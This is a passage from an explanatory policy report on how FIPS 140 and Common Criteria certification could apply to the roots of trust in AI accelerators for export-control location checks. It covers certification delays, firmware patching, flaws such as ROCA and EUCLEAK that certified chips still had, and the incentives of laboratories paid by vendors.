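The two-year wait is over, then, but a new chip will probably take longer than four months. Relabelled copies of software that the CMVP has already validated can get certificates very quickly, which pulls the average down. For example, Gigamon's module was a version of a library from the security company SafeLogic. It was still on the laboratory list that sec-certs saved for 14 October 2025, and it had a certificate a week later.

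The delay has also moved from the queue for a reviewer to the review itself. Of the 172 modules that NIST listed on 30 November 2026, only 13 were waiting for a reviewer. Another 69 were under review, and 65 were back with laboratories, which had to answer comments or resubmit. A few modules are stuck, including an SK hynix storage drive that had been waiting for a reviewer since August 2025. That may not be the CMVP's fault, because a review cannot start until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee.

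### Following a module through the queue

The status date on NIST's list marks when a module entered its current stage, not when the laboratory submitted it. Of the 172 displayed modules, 144 had a status date of 1 September 2026 or later, but they did not necessarily all arrive in the previous three months.

SafeLogic's own new module, an encryption library with algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, shows how much difference this makes. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry* gives 30 October 2025 as the date it joined the list of modules under test. The laboratory finished its work and submitted the module to the CMVP on 19 May 2026, according to SafeLogic's compliance director (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). By 24 July it was under review, according to sec-certs. On 30 November, NIST listed it as in comment resolution, with the CMVP due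 to act next and a status date of 18 November. Mistaking the status date for the submission date would make the module's time with the CMVP look like 12 days instead of 195. Including the laboratory stage, SafeLogic had been waiting for 13 months. Archer had expected a certificate before the end of 2026, which was still possible.

The table below adds three modules from hardware makers, which are closer comparisons because an accelerator is also hardware. The Nitro card handles networking and storage for Amazon's cloud servers. The Intel module appears to belong to a network card, and Vera is the Nvidia processor module mentioned earlier.

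| Module | At the laboratory | Waiting for a reviewer | Review and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nitro card | 249 days | 329 days, from May 2025 | 48 days |
| Intel FNIC | Not known | 250 days, from June 2025 | 91 days |
| SafeLogic library | 201 days | 66 days at most, from May 2026 | At least 129 days, unfinished |
| Nvidia Vera | Not known | 22 days, from August 2026 | At least 51 days |

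The stages for the Amazon, Intel and Nvidia modules come from sec-certs. Amazon's laboratory start date, September 2024, comes from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry*. Four modules are too few for an average, but the wait for a reviewer has clearly become much shorter. Amazon's module waited almost 11 months for a reviewer, and Nvidia's waited three weeks.

The laboratory column is less exact because it includes time when the vendor was fixing faults or nobody was working on the module. A vendor can list a module as under test once it has a contract with a laboratory and the laboratory has the module and its documents. Lawlor estimates that the actual testing for a typical Level 1 module takes two to four months, out of about a year in total. On 28 November 2026, NIST listed 226 modules as under test, some of them since early 2024.

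The H100, the most relevant case, took about 29 months to go from its first listing in February 2024 to its certificate in the summer of 2026. In October 2025 it was still on the laboratory list, with a new start date of 25 August 2025, so the CMVP had no report to review for nearly 20 of the 29 months. A faster CMVP would therefore have saved less than half of the time. The records do not show why the laboratory stage took so long. Nvidia may have changed the firmware, switched laboratories or had more urgent things to do.

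### Common Criteria times are harder to measure

Public lists of Common Criteria certificates normally show when a certificate was issued but not when the evaluation started, and no single list covers unfinished evaluations in every member country. The American scheme aims to finish within about six months of the formal start, but its evaluations follow protection profiles with fairly light vulnerability analysis, and vendors do much of the preparation beforehand. An evaluation at AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding level of vulnerability analysis, would probably take longer. A year seems a reasonable guess for a first attempt on an unfamiliar kind of chip.

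The published statistics are more useful on capacity. *CC Statistics 2024*, by the Spanish laboratory jtsec, reports 382 certified products in 2024, down from 470 in 2023. About half were at EAL4 or above, and 80 followed the main European profile for security chips. Laboratories therefore already evaluate dozens of small, key-holding chips a year, so evaluating a root of trust for an accelerator would not be unusual work for them.

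The work is unevenly spread, though. France certified 74 products, the United States 73 and the Netherlands 69, while Malaysia certified five. Four firmware versions a year from one vendor would nearly double the Malaysian certification body's output. These figures also predate the EUCC. In their abstract for the conference talk *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), ICCC's organisers describe the move to the European scheme as effectively finished and ask whether it has changed the number of certificates or fragmented the market.

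### What happens when a chip is current for a year

Since 2024, Nvidia has aimed to release a new data-centre accelerator every year, and AMD has adopted a similar schedule. The H100 received its FIPS 140-3 certificate about four years after it went on sale. By then, Nvidia had released the H200 and the Blackwell-generation B200 and B300, and customers were preparing for Rubin.

Suppose a chip sells evenly for 12 months before its successor replaces it. If the evaluation takes *L* months and starts *h* months before launch, the share of units that ship before the certificate is

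share = (*L* − *h*) / 12,

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 100%. For three lengths of evaluation, this gives:

| Evaluation time | Shipped uncertified if work starts at launch | Shipped uncertified if work starts 6 months before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 100% | 50% |
| 24 months | 100% | 100% |

If certification takes 24 months and starts only when the chip launches, the certificate arrives a year after the last unit has shipped, as the vendor launches the chip after next. A vendor would have been in roughly this position in 2024, when the government's part of the process alone took about two years.

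The assumption of even sales is a simplification. Production of a new accelerator usually starts slowly, and if monthly sales grow steadily from zero over a year, the share shipped in the first *L* months is (*L*/12)². A six-month evaluation that starts at launch would then miss only 25% of units. The share missed would also be smaller than the table suggests for a chip that stays on sale for two years.

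A certificate also covers chips that shipped before it was issued, provided they have the same hardware revision and the operator installs the certified firmware. Older accelerators are still worth checking, because smugglers do not deal only in the latest models and many older chips may still be in use. Nvidia's driver notes, *Version 580.126.16(Linux)*, list boards from the Ampere generation of 2020 alongside Blackwell ones, so a data centre may well be running several generations at once.

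The worst outcome is discovering a hardware flaw late. If the laboratory finds in month six that a voltage glitch makes the chip reveal its signing key, and only new silicon can fix it, customers will already have half of the year's production. Commerce could avoid this by forbidding exports until the chip is certified, but on the same figures the vendor would lose half a year of foreign sales for each generation. The industry would strongly oppose such a rule. A softer rule would let chips ship during the evaluation, with the risk that some might turn out to be impossible to verify.

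### A fix can cost a product its certificate

Firmware changes much faster than hardware. Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed location ping makes firmware 3.2 leak part of its key, and the vendor releases version 3.3 within a week. The certificate covers only 3.2, so an operator who installs the fix is running uncertified firmware. An export authority that required certified firmware without exception would force operators to keep the vulnerable version until 3.3 was certified.

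Frequent firmware updates can leave a vendor's newest version uncertified. If a vendor releases firmware every three months and each version takes two months to certify, the newest version is certified only a third of the time. If certification takes three months or more, the newest version is never certified.

Software certification already lags behind new releases. Geomys, the company that maintains the cryptographic module for the Go programming language, reported in its *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) that version 1.0.0 of the module was under review while version 1.26.0 had already shipped. The newer version's algorithm and functional tests were complete, but Geomys could not submit it without approval of its entropy source. NIST's reviewers might want data that the laboratory had not requested, under test procedures that Geomys could not find in public. The delay did not necessarily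 mean that anything was wrong with the module, and the developers could do little to shorten it.

Companies that release products yearly have the same difficulty. In late November 2026, NIST's lists showed Apple's modules for "OS 26" still in review or comment resolution, while the "OS 27" versions had been at laboratories since October. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had two successive generations of iLO, its controller for managing servers remotely, at the laboratory at the same time. An accelerator vendor on a yearly cycle should expect similar overlap between generations.

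Legitimate repairs can also change what a chip reports during attestation. Some of Nvidia's H100-generation GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses, and keep working normally. The repair changes the hardware measurements that attestation checks. According to an Nvidia advisory, drivers older than r550.127.05 did not recognise the new values, so repaired GPUs failed attestation until their owners updated the driver. A regulator that had required an older, certified driver would have ended up investigating owners over legitimate repairs.

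### Ways to shorten the wait, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to start before the chip is finished. Lawlor advises vendors to bring in a laboratory early in development, deal with the riskiest approvals first (the entropy source and the algorithms), and freeze the code before testing. In the example above, starting six months early allows a six-month evaluation to finish by launch. But a frozen design is harder to improve, and engineers find many of their own mistakes in the months before launch. Each late change means either more testing or a certificate for a design slightly different from the product. Early involvement also brings evaluators close to the engineers whose work they will judge.

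Certifying the root of trust separately and reusing it suits accelerators better, either through the FIPS 140 route for moving a subsystem into another chip or under the EUCC's rules on composite products. Storage makers already do this. On 30 November 2026, NIST's list included one "sub-chip" module from Kioxia and two from Samsung. Lawlor recommends keeping the boundary as small as is usable and reusing it as much as possible, and notes that vendors get no extra credit for a larger scope.

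Suppose a thorough evaluation of the root of trust takes 24 months, and the vendor uses the same root of trust in three yearly accelerators. If the laboratory starts when the first accelerator launches, the first two generations sell out before the certificate arrives, and only the third has a certified root of trust at launch. If it starts two years earlier, all three can launch with one. The laboratory does most of the slow physical attacks on the root of trust, the part that changes least, and then needs to examine only the rest of the location function for each new chip, which might take six months.

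With this approach, one flaw in the shared component would affect three generations of chips. The vendor would also have a reason to keep an ageing design even as attack techniques got better, because improving it would mean losing the certificate.

For firmware, the more important remedy is a fast maintenance procedure. The CMVP has shorter routes for some changes. Similarly, under Common Criteria, a certification body can extend a certificate to a product with minor changes after reading the vendor's analysis of their effect, while major changes go back to the laboratory. The EUCC also allows a vendor to have its patching process evaluated in advance. All of these depend on somebody correctly deciding that a change is small. The vendor makes the first assessment and knows the code best, but it also has a strong interest in classifying the change as small. Many small changes can also add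 up to a product very different from the one the laboratory evaluated.

Commerce and its partners could go further and treat a security fix as certified for, say, 90 days while officials review it. The certification body would record the new firmware's hash immediately so that attestation would still work. This would probably suit an export authority, since a known flaw is usually more dangerous than a new patch. A host country worried about undeclared functions might object, because the company could easily add one in an urgent update that nobody outside it has examined.

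Provisional certificates apply the same idea to whole products, but they had drawbacks when the CMVP tried them. Interim validations lasted two years instead of five, and atsec attributed their "reduced assurance" to a less rigorous review. The CMVP could not promise that federal agencies would accept them when buying products. Vendors could make only limited updates to an interim certificate, including vulnerability fixes, but could extend it to five years by submitting further documents.

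Two years would cover the period of sale for an accelerator with a 12-month sales cycle, but not the chip's working life. The larger problem is that another government has more reason to trust the official review than any other part of the process. If that review becomes lighter, a state that recognises the certificate relies more heavily on a private laboratory in another country. Two agencies that already run a programme together can accept this more easily than the CCRA's thirty-six members can.

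Automation could save time without lowering the standard. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft guide in 2026 on automating the CMVP, with public comments due by 1 June. Laboratories would use a standard protocol to submit test evidence in a structured form that software can check, instead of sending long reports for people to read. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), who include staff from NIST, Amazon, Cisco and atsec, say the project aims to make the CMVP more efficient and timely. Eventually a vendor might run many of the tests automatically whenever it changed its firmware, which would help a great deal with patches.

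The automation project has progressed slowly. It had a demonstration server by May 2025, but Lawlor still described it as a prototype in October. In April 2026 NIST was due to present a roadmap for adopting it, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026*. NIST had only just finalised the project's status report for September 2024. The shorter queue in 2026 is therefore probably due more to focused reviews than to automation.

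Automation also works best on the parts of certification where an accelerator needs the least help. Software can confirm that a signature algorithm gives correct results, that a new firmware version still rejects old location requests, and that no required document is missing. Hardware at Levels 2 to 4 also needs physical tests, which means shipping samples to a laboratory or bringing testers to the equipment. The search for new attacks at AVA_VAN.5 has no fixed list of steps to automate.

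## What has gone wrong in products that held certificates

Even a slow and thorough evaluation can miss a serious flaw. Between 2012 and 2024, researchers recovered secret keys from several families of certified chips. Most were smartcard chips or Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips in computers. These chips hold keys and sign statements, much as the root of trust on an AI chip does.

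### Certified parts used in unprotected ways

Around 2006 or 2007, Taiwan's interior ministry began issuing a smartcard that let citizens file taxes and deal with the government online. BSI had certified the card's chip at EAL4+, and the United States and Canada had validated the card at FIPS 140-2 Level 2, according to SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, the website of the researchers who found the card's flaw. Taiwan is outside the CCRA, so no arrangement committed the ministry to accepting foreign certificates, but it relied on them.

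Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, collected more than two million public keys from the programme's database in March 2012 and worked out the private keys for 184 of them. Anyone who did the same could impersonate the cardholders. The chip's random-number generator sometimes failed badly. The card's software could test for such failures, but it also had a mode that skipped the tests. The ministry estimated that about 10,000 cards had been issued in that mode. SmartFacts reports that this was due to "human error".

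Neither certificate was strictly wrong. The FIPS 140-2 certificate applied only to cards "operated in FIPS mode", and under BSI's report, the developer of the card's software was responsible for some processing of the random numbers, but nobody enforced these conditions. An accelerator may also have debug settings or older start-up modes, and an owner who wants to fake its location will pick the least protected one. Bernstein and colleagues recommended certifications that prohibit error-prone interfaces. For a location function, a laboratory would then fail any chip whose owner can switch the protections off.

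The ministry's first response was too narrow. It revoked and replaced only the 103 weak keys that the researchers reported in April 2012. More than a year later, the researchers showed that other keys were weak too, and the ministry began tracing the whole batch of cards through 408 registration offices. An export authority would repeat the mistake if it blocked one leaked attestation key but kept trusting every other chip of the same design.

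A product can also misuse a sound component. In 2019 researchers published Minerva, a group of flaws in which the time a device took to sign revealed its key. The researchers had no access to the designs, and *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis* (Svenda, 2025) uses the case as an example of testing a device from the outside. One affected smartcard, Athena IDProtect, had certificates under both the Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2.

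*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers traced the card's weakness to a separately certified library from the chipmaker Atmel. The library's security target listed secure functions and faster ones that lacked the same protection, and the card's software had probably used the fast ones by mistake. A vendor that certifies a root of trust once and builds it into three generations of accelerator could make this kind of mistake in each generation.

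### Flaws that evaluators missed

In the ROCA case, the certified component itself was faulty. A library that Infineon supplied with its security chips generated weak keys, and anyone who had a device's public key could compute the private one without touching the device. In 2017 the computing time would have cost at most $76 for a 1024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2048-bit key, according to CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), the disclosure page of the research centre that found the flaw. A smuggler might be willing to pay $40,000 to hide a rack of accelerators.

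Some of the affected chips had EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 certificates. Nemec, Sys and colleagues had confirmed about 760,000 weak keys when they disclosed the flaw, and estimated in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. Matyas and Svenda (2026), in *sec-certs*, put the figure at more than a billion.

Nemec and colleagues found the flaw without the library's source code, by studying large numbers of keys that the chips had produced. A laboratory could have done the same, even though they write that the library was supplied only as compiled files for certification too. An evaluation of an accelerator's root of trust should include this kind of bulk test, which takes little work compared with opening the chip.

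Two years later, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, recovered a signing key from an STMicroelectronics TPM in 80 minutes. The chip had an EAL4+ certificate and a FIPS 140-2 Level 2 validation. The flaw was another timing leak, and the protection profile for TPMs required resistance to timing attacks. The evaluators had therefore accepted a false claim about a kind of attack they were supposed to consider. The researchers reported the flaw on 15 May 2019 and confirmed on 12 September that STMicroelectronics' updated chip resisted their attack. They argued that evaluation should evolve continuously as attacks improve.

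The most discouraging case is EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, which Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published in September 2024. It allowed someone with physical access to a device to copy its signing key. The affected products included YubiKey 5 login keys. By Roche's account, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

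If 80 independent evaluations had each had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. So either each evaluation's chance was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were not independent. The second explanation is at least partly right, because laboratories reuse earlier results when they re-evaluate a product. The number of certificates a component holds is therefore little reassurance to a government if most of them rest on the same original analysis.

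### Attacks outside the claim

In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could undermine attestation by the Intel and AMD processors used for confidential computing. The companies replied that their stated threat models exclude such access.

That exclusion is defensible for the customers these features were meant for. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company mostly worries about malicious software and dishonest administrators, and it can reasonably assume that nobody will take the machine apart. An export authority cannot assume this, because the suspected violator owns the chip. An evaluation under the vendors' threat model would therefore give the authority no assurance against physical tampering by the owner.

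Other vendors have made exclusions that are harder to defend. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a device to the camera's local network. The evaluators therefore probably did not test its network interface, even though the camera's purpose is to send video over a network.

### What happened to the certificates

The cases differ greatly in how long the flaw went unnoticed and how many certificates it touched:

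| Case | Time before researchers reported the flaw | Common Criteria certificates involved |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's citizen cards | About 5 years after the cards came out | 1, plus a FIPS 140-2 validation |
| ROCA | About 5 years or more | 16 directly, and 119 others that refer to them |
| TPM-Fail | About a year after the chip's 2018 certificate | 6 |
| Minerva (Athena card) | About 7 years after the card's certificate | 2 at first, and 32 others that may be affected |
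| EUCLEAK | 14 years | About 80 evaluations |

The counts for ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva come from Janovsky and colleagues. A product that refers to a flawed one does not always use the flawed part, so the larger numbers for ROCA and Minerva are probably too high. Matyas and Svenda report more than 50 affected products for ROCA. Each time ends when somebody reported the flaw, but an intelligence agency could have found any of these flaws earlier and kept quiet.

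Certification bodies did not always withdraw the certificates. One German EAL5+ certificate, which sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* matches to the flawed ROCA library, is listed as valid for a full five-year term, from June 2015 to June 2020. The vendor should have known about the flaw for more than half of that term. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) describes another case, in which four certificates were archived together after a vulnerability was discovered. New certificates soon followed, and they reused the old evaluation results.

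Outsiders can seldom tell why a certificate ended early, because the public lists do not give reasons. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates in their 2023 data that lasted less than a year, and could link only two to a known vulnerability. For AI chips, certification bodies would need to state the reason, since an export authority should treat a chip with a leaked key differently from one whose vendor stopped paying for renewals.

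A certification body can also narrow a certificate and leave the product on the market. On 7 November 2024 BSI (2024) recertified an Infineon chip at EAL6+. Customers could still order the chip with version 1.02.013 of the library, the version involved in ROCA, but the certificate no longer covered key generation or a common type of signature with that version. BSI described part of the recertification as "scope reduction". The limit on key generation is consistent with ROCA, and the limit on signatures may be a response to Roche's EUCLEAK findings from two months earlier.

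Narrowing the certificate's scope is sensible when devices in use cannot be updated, and BSI discloses it openly in its report. However, the limits are on page 20 of 31, while the first page still shows "EAL 6". An official who accepted the certificate for an accelerator's root of trust would have to check that it still covered the function that signs location replies.

Smaller fixes are even harder to follow. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products with known vulnerabilities. In one, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Another, issued three years after the product was certified, fixed three flaws that had been public before certification. Several updates classed a flaw as out of scope and gave the reasoning only in a confidential report.

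### How one flaw reaches many products

Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, who also worked on ROCA and Minerva, built the sec-certs software partly because nobody could easily tell which certified products a new flaw affected. It collects the public documents for each certificate, converts them to text, and compares the product's vendor, name and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. When two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

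To map dependencies, the software searches each product's documents for the certificate numbers of other products. A second program uses the surrounding sentences to classify whether one product uses part of the other or replaces it as a newer version. The researchers trained and tested this second program on 400 references they had labelled by hand, and estimate its error rate at about 10%. By March 2026 the map had 5,780 products and 3,007 references, according to Matyas and Svenda.

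The map shows heavy dependence on a few chips. The ten most widely used products are inside 16% of all active smartcards. All ten are small processors, typically with cryptographic functions. More widely used products also tend to have higher assurance levels. *Chain of trust* estimated, from 15 clusters of related products, that a critical flaw in a cluster's most used product would spread to about 70% of the others. The estimate excludes the largest cluster, which has 707 products and was too big to check by hand. The paper describes ROCA as the kind of event to expect from such a structure.

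AI accelerators would probably be even more concentrated, since one company designs most of them. One missed flaw in its root of trust could affect most of the chips an export authority wants to track.

The same data show that certification bodies differ in how strictly they treat old components. German and Dutch rules require a new assessment of the oldest certificate in a layered product every 18 months. In the 2023 data, only 1% of Dutch smartcard certificates relied on a component certificate older than that, compared with 23% of German ones. Unpublished reassessments may explain some of the gap. In Spain, only 43% of products were within the 18-month limit. Yet the CCRA's members have agreed to treat certificates from all three countries alike.

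### Whether higher levels go with fewer flaws

About 7% of the certified products in the 2023 study had at least one known vulnerability. Janovsky and colleagues compared these products' assurance levels with the number and severity of their flaws, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means higher assurance levels go with fewer or milder flaws.

| Measure | Number of known flaws | Average severity |
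|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Grade of vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |

Products with higher assurance levels therefore had about as many known flaws as the others, but their flaws tended to be less severe. The researchers call the correlation between assurance level and severity (−0.3) strong, although most statisticians would call it modest.

This result is of little use for judging a root of trust, because the researchers left out smartcards. Smartcards and similar devices account for about a third of the certificates on sec-certs' Common Criteria page, but their makers rarely report flaws to the public database. The software found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the category, ROCA and a 2021 flaw in chips from NXP.

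For the remaining products, the correlation may have little to do with evaluation. Simple devices may reach a high level more easily, and they have less code that can go wrong. Researchers study popular products more closely and so find more flaws in them. The software also counts a flaw against a product even when the vulnerable part was outside the evaluated scope. One vendor may certify many versions of the same product, which makes the sample look larger than it is.

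### Would uncertified chips be worse?

Certified chips may still be much safer than uncertified ones, and some of the evidence supports this. In Taiwan, the ministry's explanation implies that the weak cards were running outside the certified mode. If all 184 weak keys came from those 10,000 cards, and each card had two keys, slightly under 1% of the batch's keys were weak. In the same period, other researchers broke tens of thousands of keys on the internet, many of them from routers and firewalls that nobody had evaluated for cryptographic security.

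Moghimi and colleagues needed 80 minutes to recover a key from the certified STMicroelectronics chip, but only four minutes for Intel's firmware-based TPM, which computer makers can use instead of a dedicated chip. They also recovered a key from the Intel version over a local network in about five hours. The slower attack on the certified chip is what one would expect if certification made attacks harder, but the two products differ in so many ways that certification may not be the reason.

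Published failures are also a biased sample. Breaking a certified chip makes a better paper than breaking an uncertified one, and the public never hears about flaws that a laboratory finds and the vendor fixes before the certificate is issued. Counting broken certified products cannot settle whether certified products are more secure, because nobody has a matching count for uncertified products that received the same scrutiny.

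A fair test would compare pairs of chips with the same function and similar age, one certified and one not. An independent team would get the same time and equipment for each chip, without knowing which was certified, and record how long it took to extract a key. Pairs from the same vendor would be best, because otherwise the test might only show which company has better engineers. Certification bodies could help with little effort by publishing how many serious flaws their laboratories found before approval. Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to believe that certification removes some flaws, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

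### Shared mistakes and shared warnings

Recognition makes each evaluation matter more, because more governments rely on it. Suppose a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw in an accelerator. The chance that the flaw is missed is about 3% if five governments each commission an independent evaluation, but 50% if four of them rely on the fifth's. The real difference is probably smaller, since EUCLEAK suggests that laboratories tend to miss the same things, but separate evaluations would still provide some protection that recognition removes.

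A discovery in one country can also protect all the others if the warning reaches them in a form they can use, which did not happen in the ROCA affair. The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017. On 20 June, after a report from an affected Austrian health provider, a confidential memo went to all EU members. Estonia, whose national identity cards had the same flaw, learned of the problem only at the beginning of September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

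The memo named two certified products and the company that built them, but not Infineon. Estonia's card had a French certificate and used a different Infineon chip with the same library. Janovsky and colleagues found that following references between certificates was not enough to connect the two named products to the Estonian card. An expert also had to recognise that they shared the library. When the flaw became public in October, CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, warned that certified devices were affected and pointed users to tools for testing their keys.

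BSI requires certificate holders to report vulnerabilities to it immediately, and the EUCC rules now require national authorities to share such reports with one another. An arrangement for AI chips would need to place the same duty on members outside Europe, with an exception to the secrecy rules that protect vendors. It should also specify what a warning contains. If the warning lists the root of trust, the library version and the hashes of the affected firmware, each government can compare them with its own attestation records and find the vulnerable chips the same day.

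## Whether laboratories paid by vendors can be trusted

The evaluators who missed the ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws may have made honest mistakes, since academic researchers also took years to find them. But laboratories have a financial reason to search less thoroughly. The vendor chooses the laboratory, pays it, often writes the security target, and decides whether to hire it again for the next product.

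Governments accepted laboratories paid by vendors partly to speed up evaluations. In the 1980s, engineers at the US National Security Agency evaluated computer systems themselves. According to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*, this often took two to three years, and certified products lagged well behind the market. European governments instead licensed commercial laboratories for the less demanding evaluations, and the Common Criteria spread that model.

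Buyers cannot easily tell a careful evaluation from a careless one. Anderson and Fuloria compare them to buyers in the economist George Akerlof's imaginary used-car market, where half the cars are worth $2,000 and half $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell the cars apart won't pay $2,000, so owners of good cars keep them, and most of the cars left for sale are bad. An inspection certificate solves this only if buyers can trust the inspector. An export authority that receives two certificates at the same level cannot see that one laboratory attacked the chip for 60 days and the other for 20.

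### When leniency pays

Suppose a laboratory is evaluating an accelerator's root of trust, and one of its engineers suspects that a voltage glitch might reveal the signing key. Following up the suspicion would cost the laboratory $100,000 in staff time and would delay the vendor's launch. The laboratory expects $3 million in future profit from this vendor, and a delay would raise the chance that the vendor leaves by 30 percentage points. By dropping the matter, the laboratory gains

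$100,000 + 0.3 × $3,000,000 = $1,000,000.

The risk is that somebody later finds the flaw and the laboratory loses its licence. If the licence is worth $20 million in future profit, leniency pays whenever the chance of losing it is below 5%. These figures are invented, but they show what the incentive depends on:

| Situation | Gain from dropping the matter | Chance of losing the licence needed to deter it |
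|---|---|---|
| The vendor is worth $3 million to the laboratory | $1 million | 5% |
| The vendor is worth $10 million, half the laboratory's future profit | $3.1 million | 15.5% |
| An authority assigns the work, so the vendor cannot leave | $0.1 million | 0.5% |

An evaluator can be too lenient with a vendor without taking a bribe. They can accept the vendor's explanation of an odd result, or stop testing when the budgeted days run out, and believe that this was reasonable.

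Mutual recognition lets a vendor choose among countries as well as laboratories. If the US government treats certificates from all the CCRA's authorising members alike, a vendor can go to the one with the most lenient reviewers. National practice varies. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, organised a workshop in April 2026 because its members needed to harmonise how they accredit bodies for the EUCC, especially laboratories. A vendor may also choose a country for other reasons, such as its laboratories' expertise or a shorter queue, so the choice alone is not evidence that the vendor wanted a lenient review.

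### The cases behind the suspicion

Much of the criticism comes from Ross Anderson's group at Cambridge, which studied how incentives lead to security failures. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, report that laboratories with high standards complain that those standards lose them business. They also knew of no case in which an authority had revoked a laboratory's licence. Anderson and Fuloria had earlier made the same observation, and suggested that the authorities occasionally make an example of a laboratory.

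Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson's best-known case is a payment terminal, the Ingenico i3300, on which shoppers in Britain typed their card PINs. Under the relevant protection profile, tampering with one terminal should have cost at least $25,000. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* describes how the researchers tapped the terminal's card data and PINs with a paper clip and recorded them with a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment. The terminal also had a rear compartment where a criminal could hide the tap.

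APACS, the British banks' trade association, had approved the terminal as "Common Criteria Evaluated". A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government certification body had reviewed the work. APACS would not name the laboratory, release the evaluation report or withdraw the approval.

The case proves that a laboratory passed a product that was easy to attack, but the vendor's payment may not have been the reason. The evaluators may have been incompetent, or the profile may have included a requirement that no cheap terminal could meet. The case is also weak evidence against the CCRA, because the official review that the CCRA requires never took place, and if anything it illustrates why that review is needed.

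Lab capture explains another of their cases less well. IBM's 4758, a device that protects banks' cryptographic keys, had a FIPS 140 certificate at Level 4. Researchers extracted keys by exploiting the banking software that ran on it, which the certificate did not cover. The attack did not breach the hardware that the laboratory had tested. Customers wrongly assumed that the certificate covered the whole product, and a laboratory with no financial ties to IBM could have issued the same report.

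The clearest account of shopping for a laboratory across borders concerns digital tachographs, which record how long truck drivers have been at the wheel. In the late 1990s, the British and German governments objected that French proposals for the devices were insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French responded by writing a protection profile that suited their own industry and having an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the result. Challenging it would have undermined confidence in Britain's own laboratories. Here a government did the shopping, and the British officials who should have overseen the laboratory had their own reason to protect its reputation.

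Certification can also attract untrustworthy customers. TRUSTe was an industry scheme that gave websites a seal of approval for privacy. Moore's lecture slides, *Economics*, cite research by Ben Edelman, who found that 5.4% of websites with the seal distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all websites. A dishonest operator may find it cheaper to buy a seal than to behave well. This is less likely when an evaluation takes months and requires design documents, but a vendor with a weak location function would still gain more from a lenient laboratory than a vendor with a strong one would.

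The Cambridge work therefore shows that bad evaluations happen and that laboratories have incentives to be lenient. The claim that these incentives cause the bad evaluations is an inference. Testing it would require comparing the same laboratories' work when vendors pay them and when someone else does.

### What the public counts show

The public statistics do not include a pass rate, though a very high one might be a warning sign. jtsec counts only issued certificates, so its figures leave out evaluations that failed or that vendors abandoned. Even a count of official refusals would miss most failures, because a vendor whose product is doing badly can fix it, narrow the claim or withdraw.

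Thirty-one laboratories and laboratory groups evaluated the 382 products certified in 2024. SGS Brightsight evaluated 81 of them, and the three largest groups evaluated 166, or 43%. (jtsec belongs to the second-largest group, Applus+.) Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. For these laboratories the total is about 900, low enough for US competition authorities to regard the market as unconcentrated. Vendors of ordinary products therefore have plenty of laboratories to choose from, but fewer laboratories are able to physically attack a chip, so vendors that need this have less choice.

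Laboratories can also gain or lose a great deal of work in a year. Between 2023 and 2024, the French laboratory CEA-Leti fell from 58 certified products to 23, while two French competitors, Thales and Serma, gained 23 between them. France's total fell by only 13. The simplest explanation is that some vendors switched laboratories, although several large projects may have finished at the same time. A laboratory therefore seems to have reason to worry about losing customers, though the figures are not evidence that vendors were looking for leniency.

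Some of those customers are large. The chipmaker NXP had 37 products certified in 2024, more than the total evaluated by any laboratory outside the top three. Thales runs a laboratory that evaluated 27 products, and it also had 17 products of its own certified. The statistics do not show whether its laboratory evaluated any of those 17.

### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence that payment changes what inspectors report comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to get a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factories hire and pay the auditors, who measure emissions and send the results to the state's pollution control board.

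The formal safeguards resembled those for security laboratories. The board certified the auditors, could decertify any who filed false reports, and did not let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, should have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

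Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board for two years. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
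- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant or the auditor.
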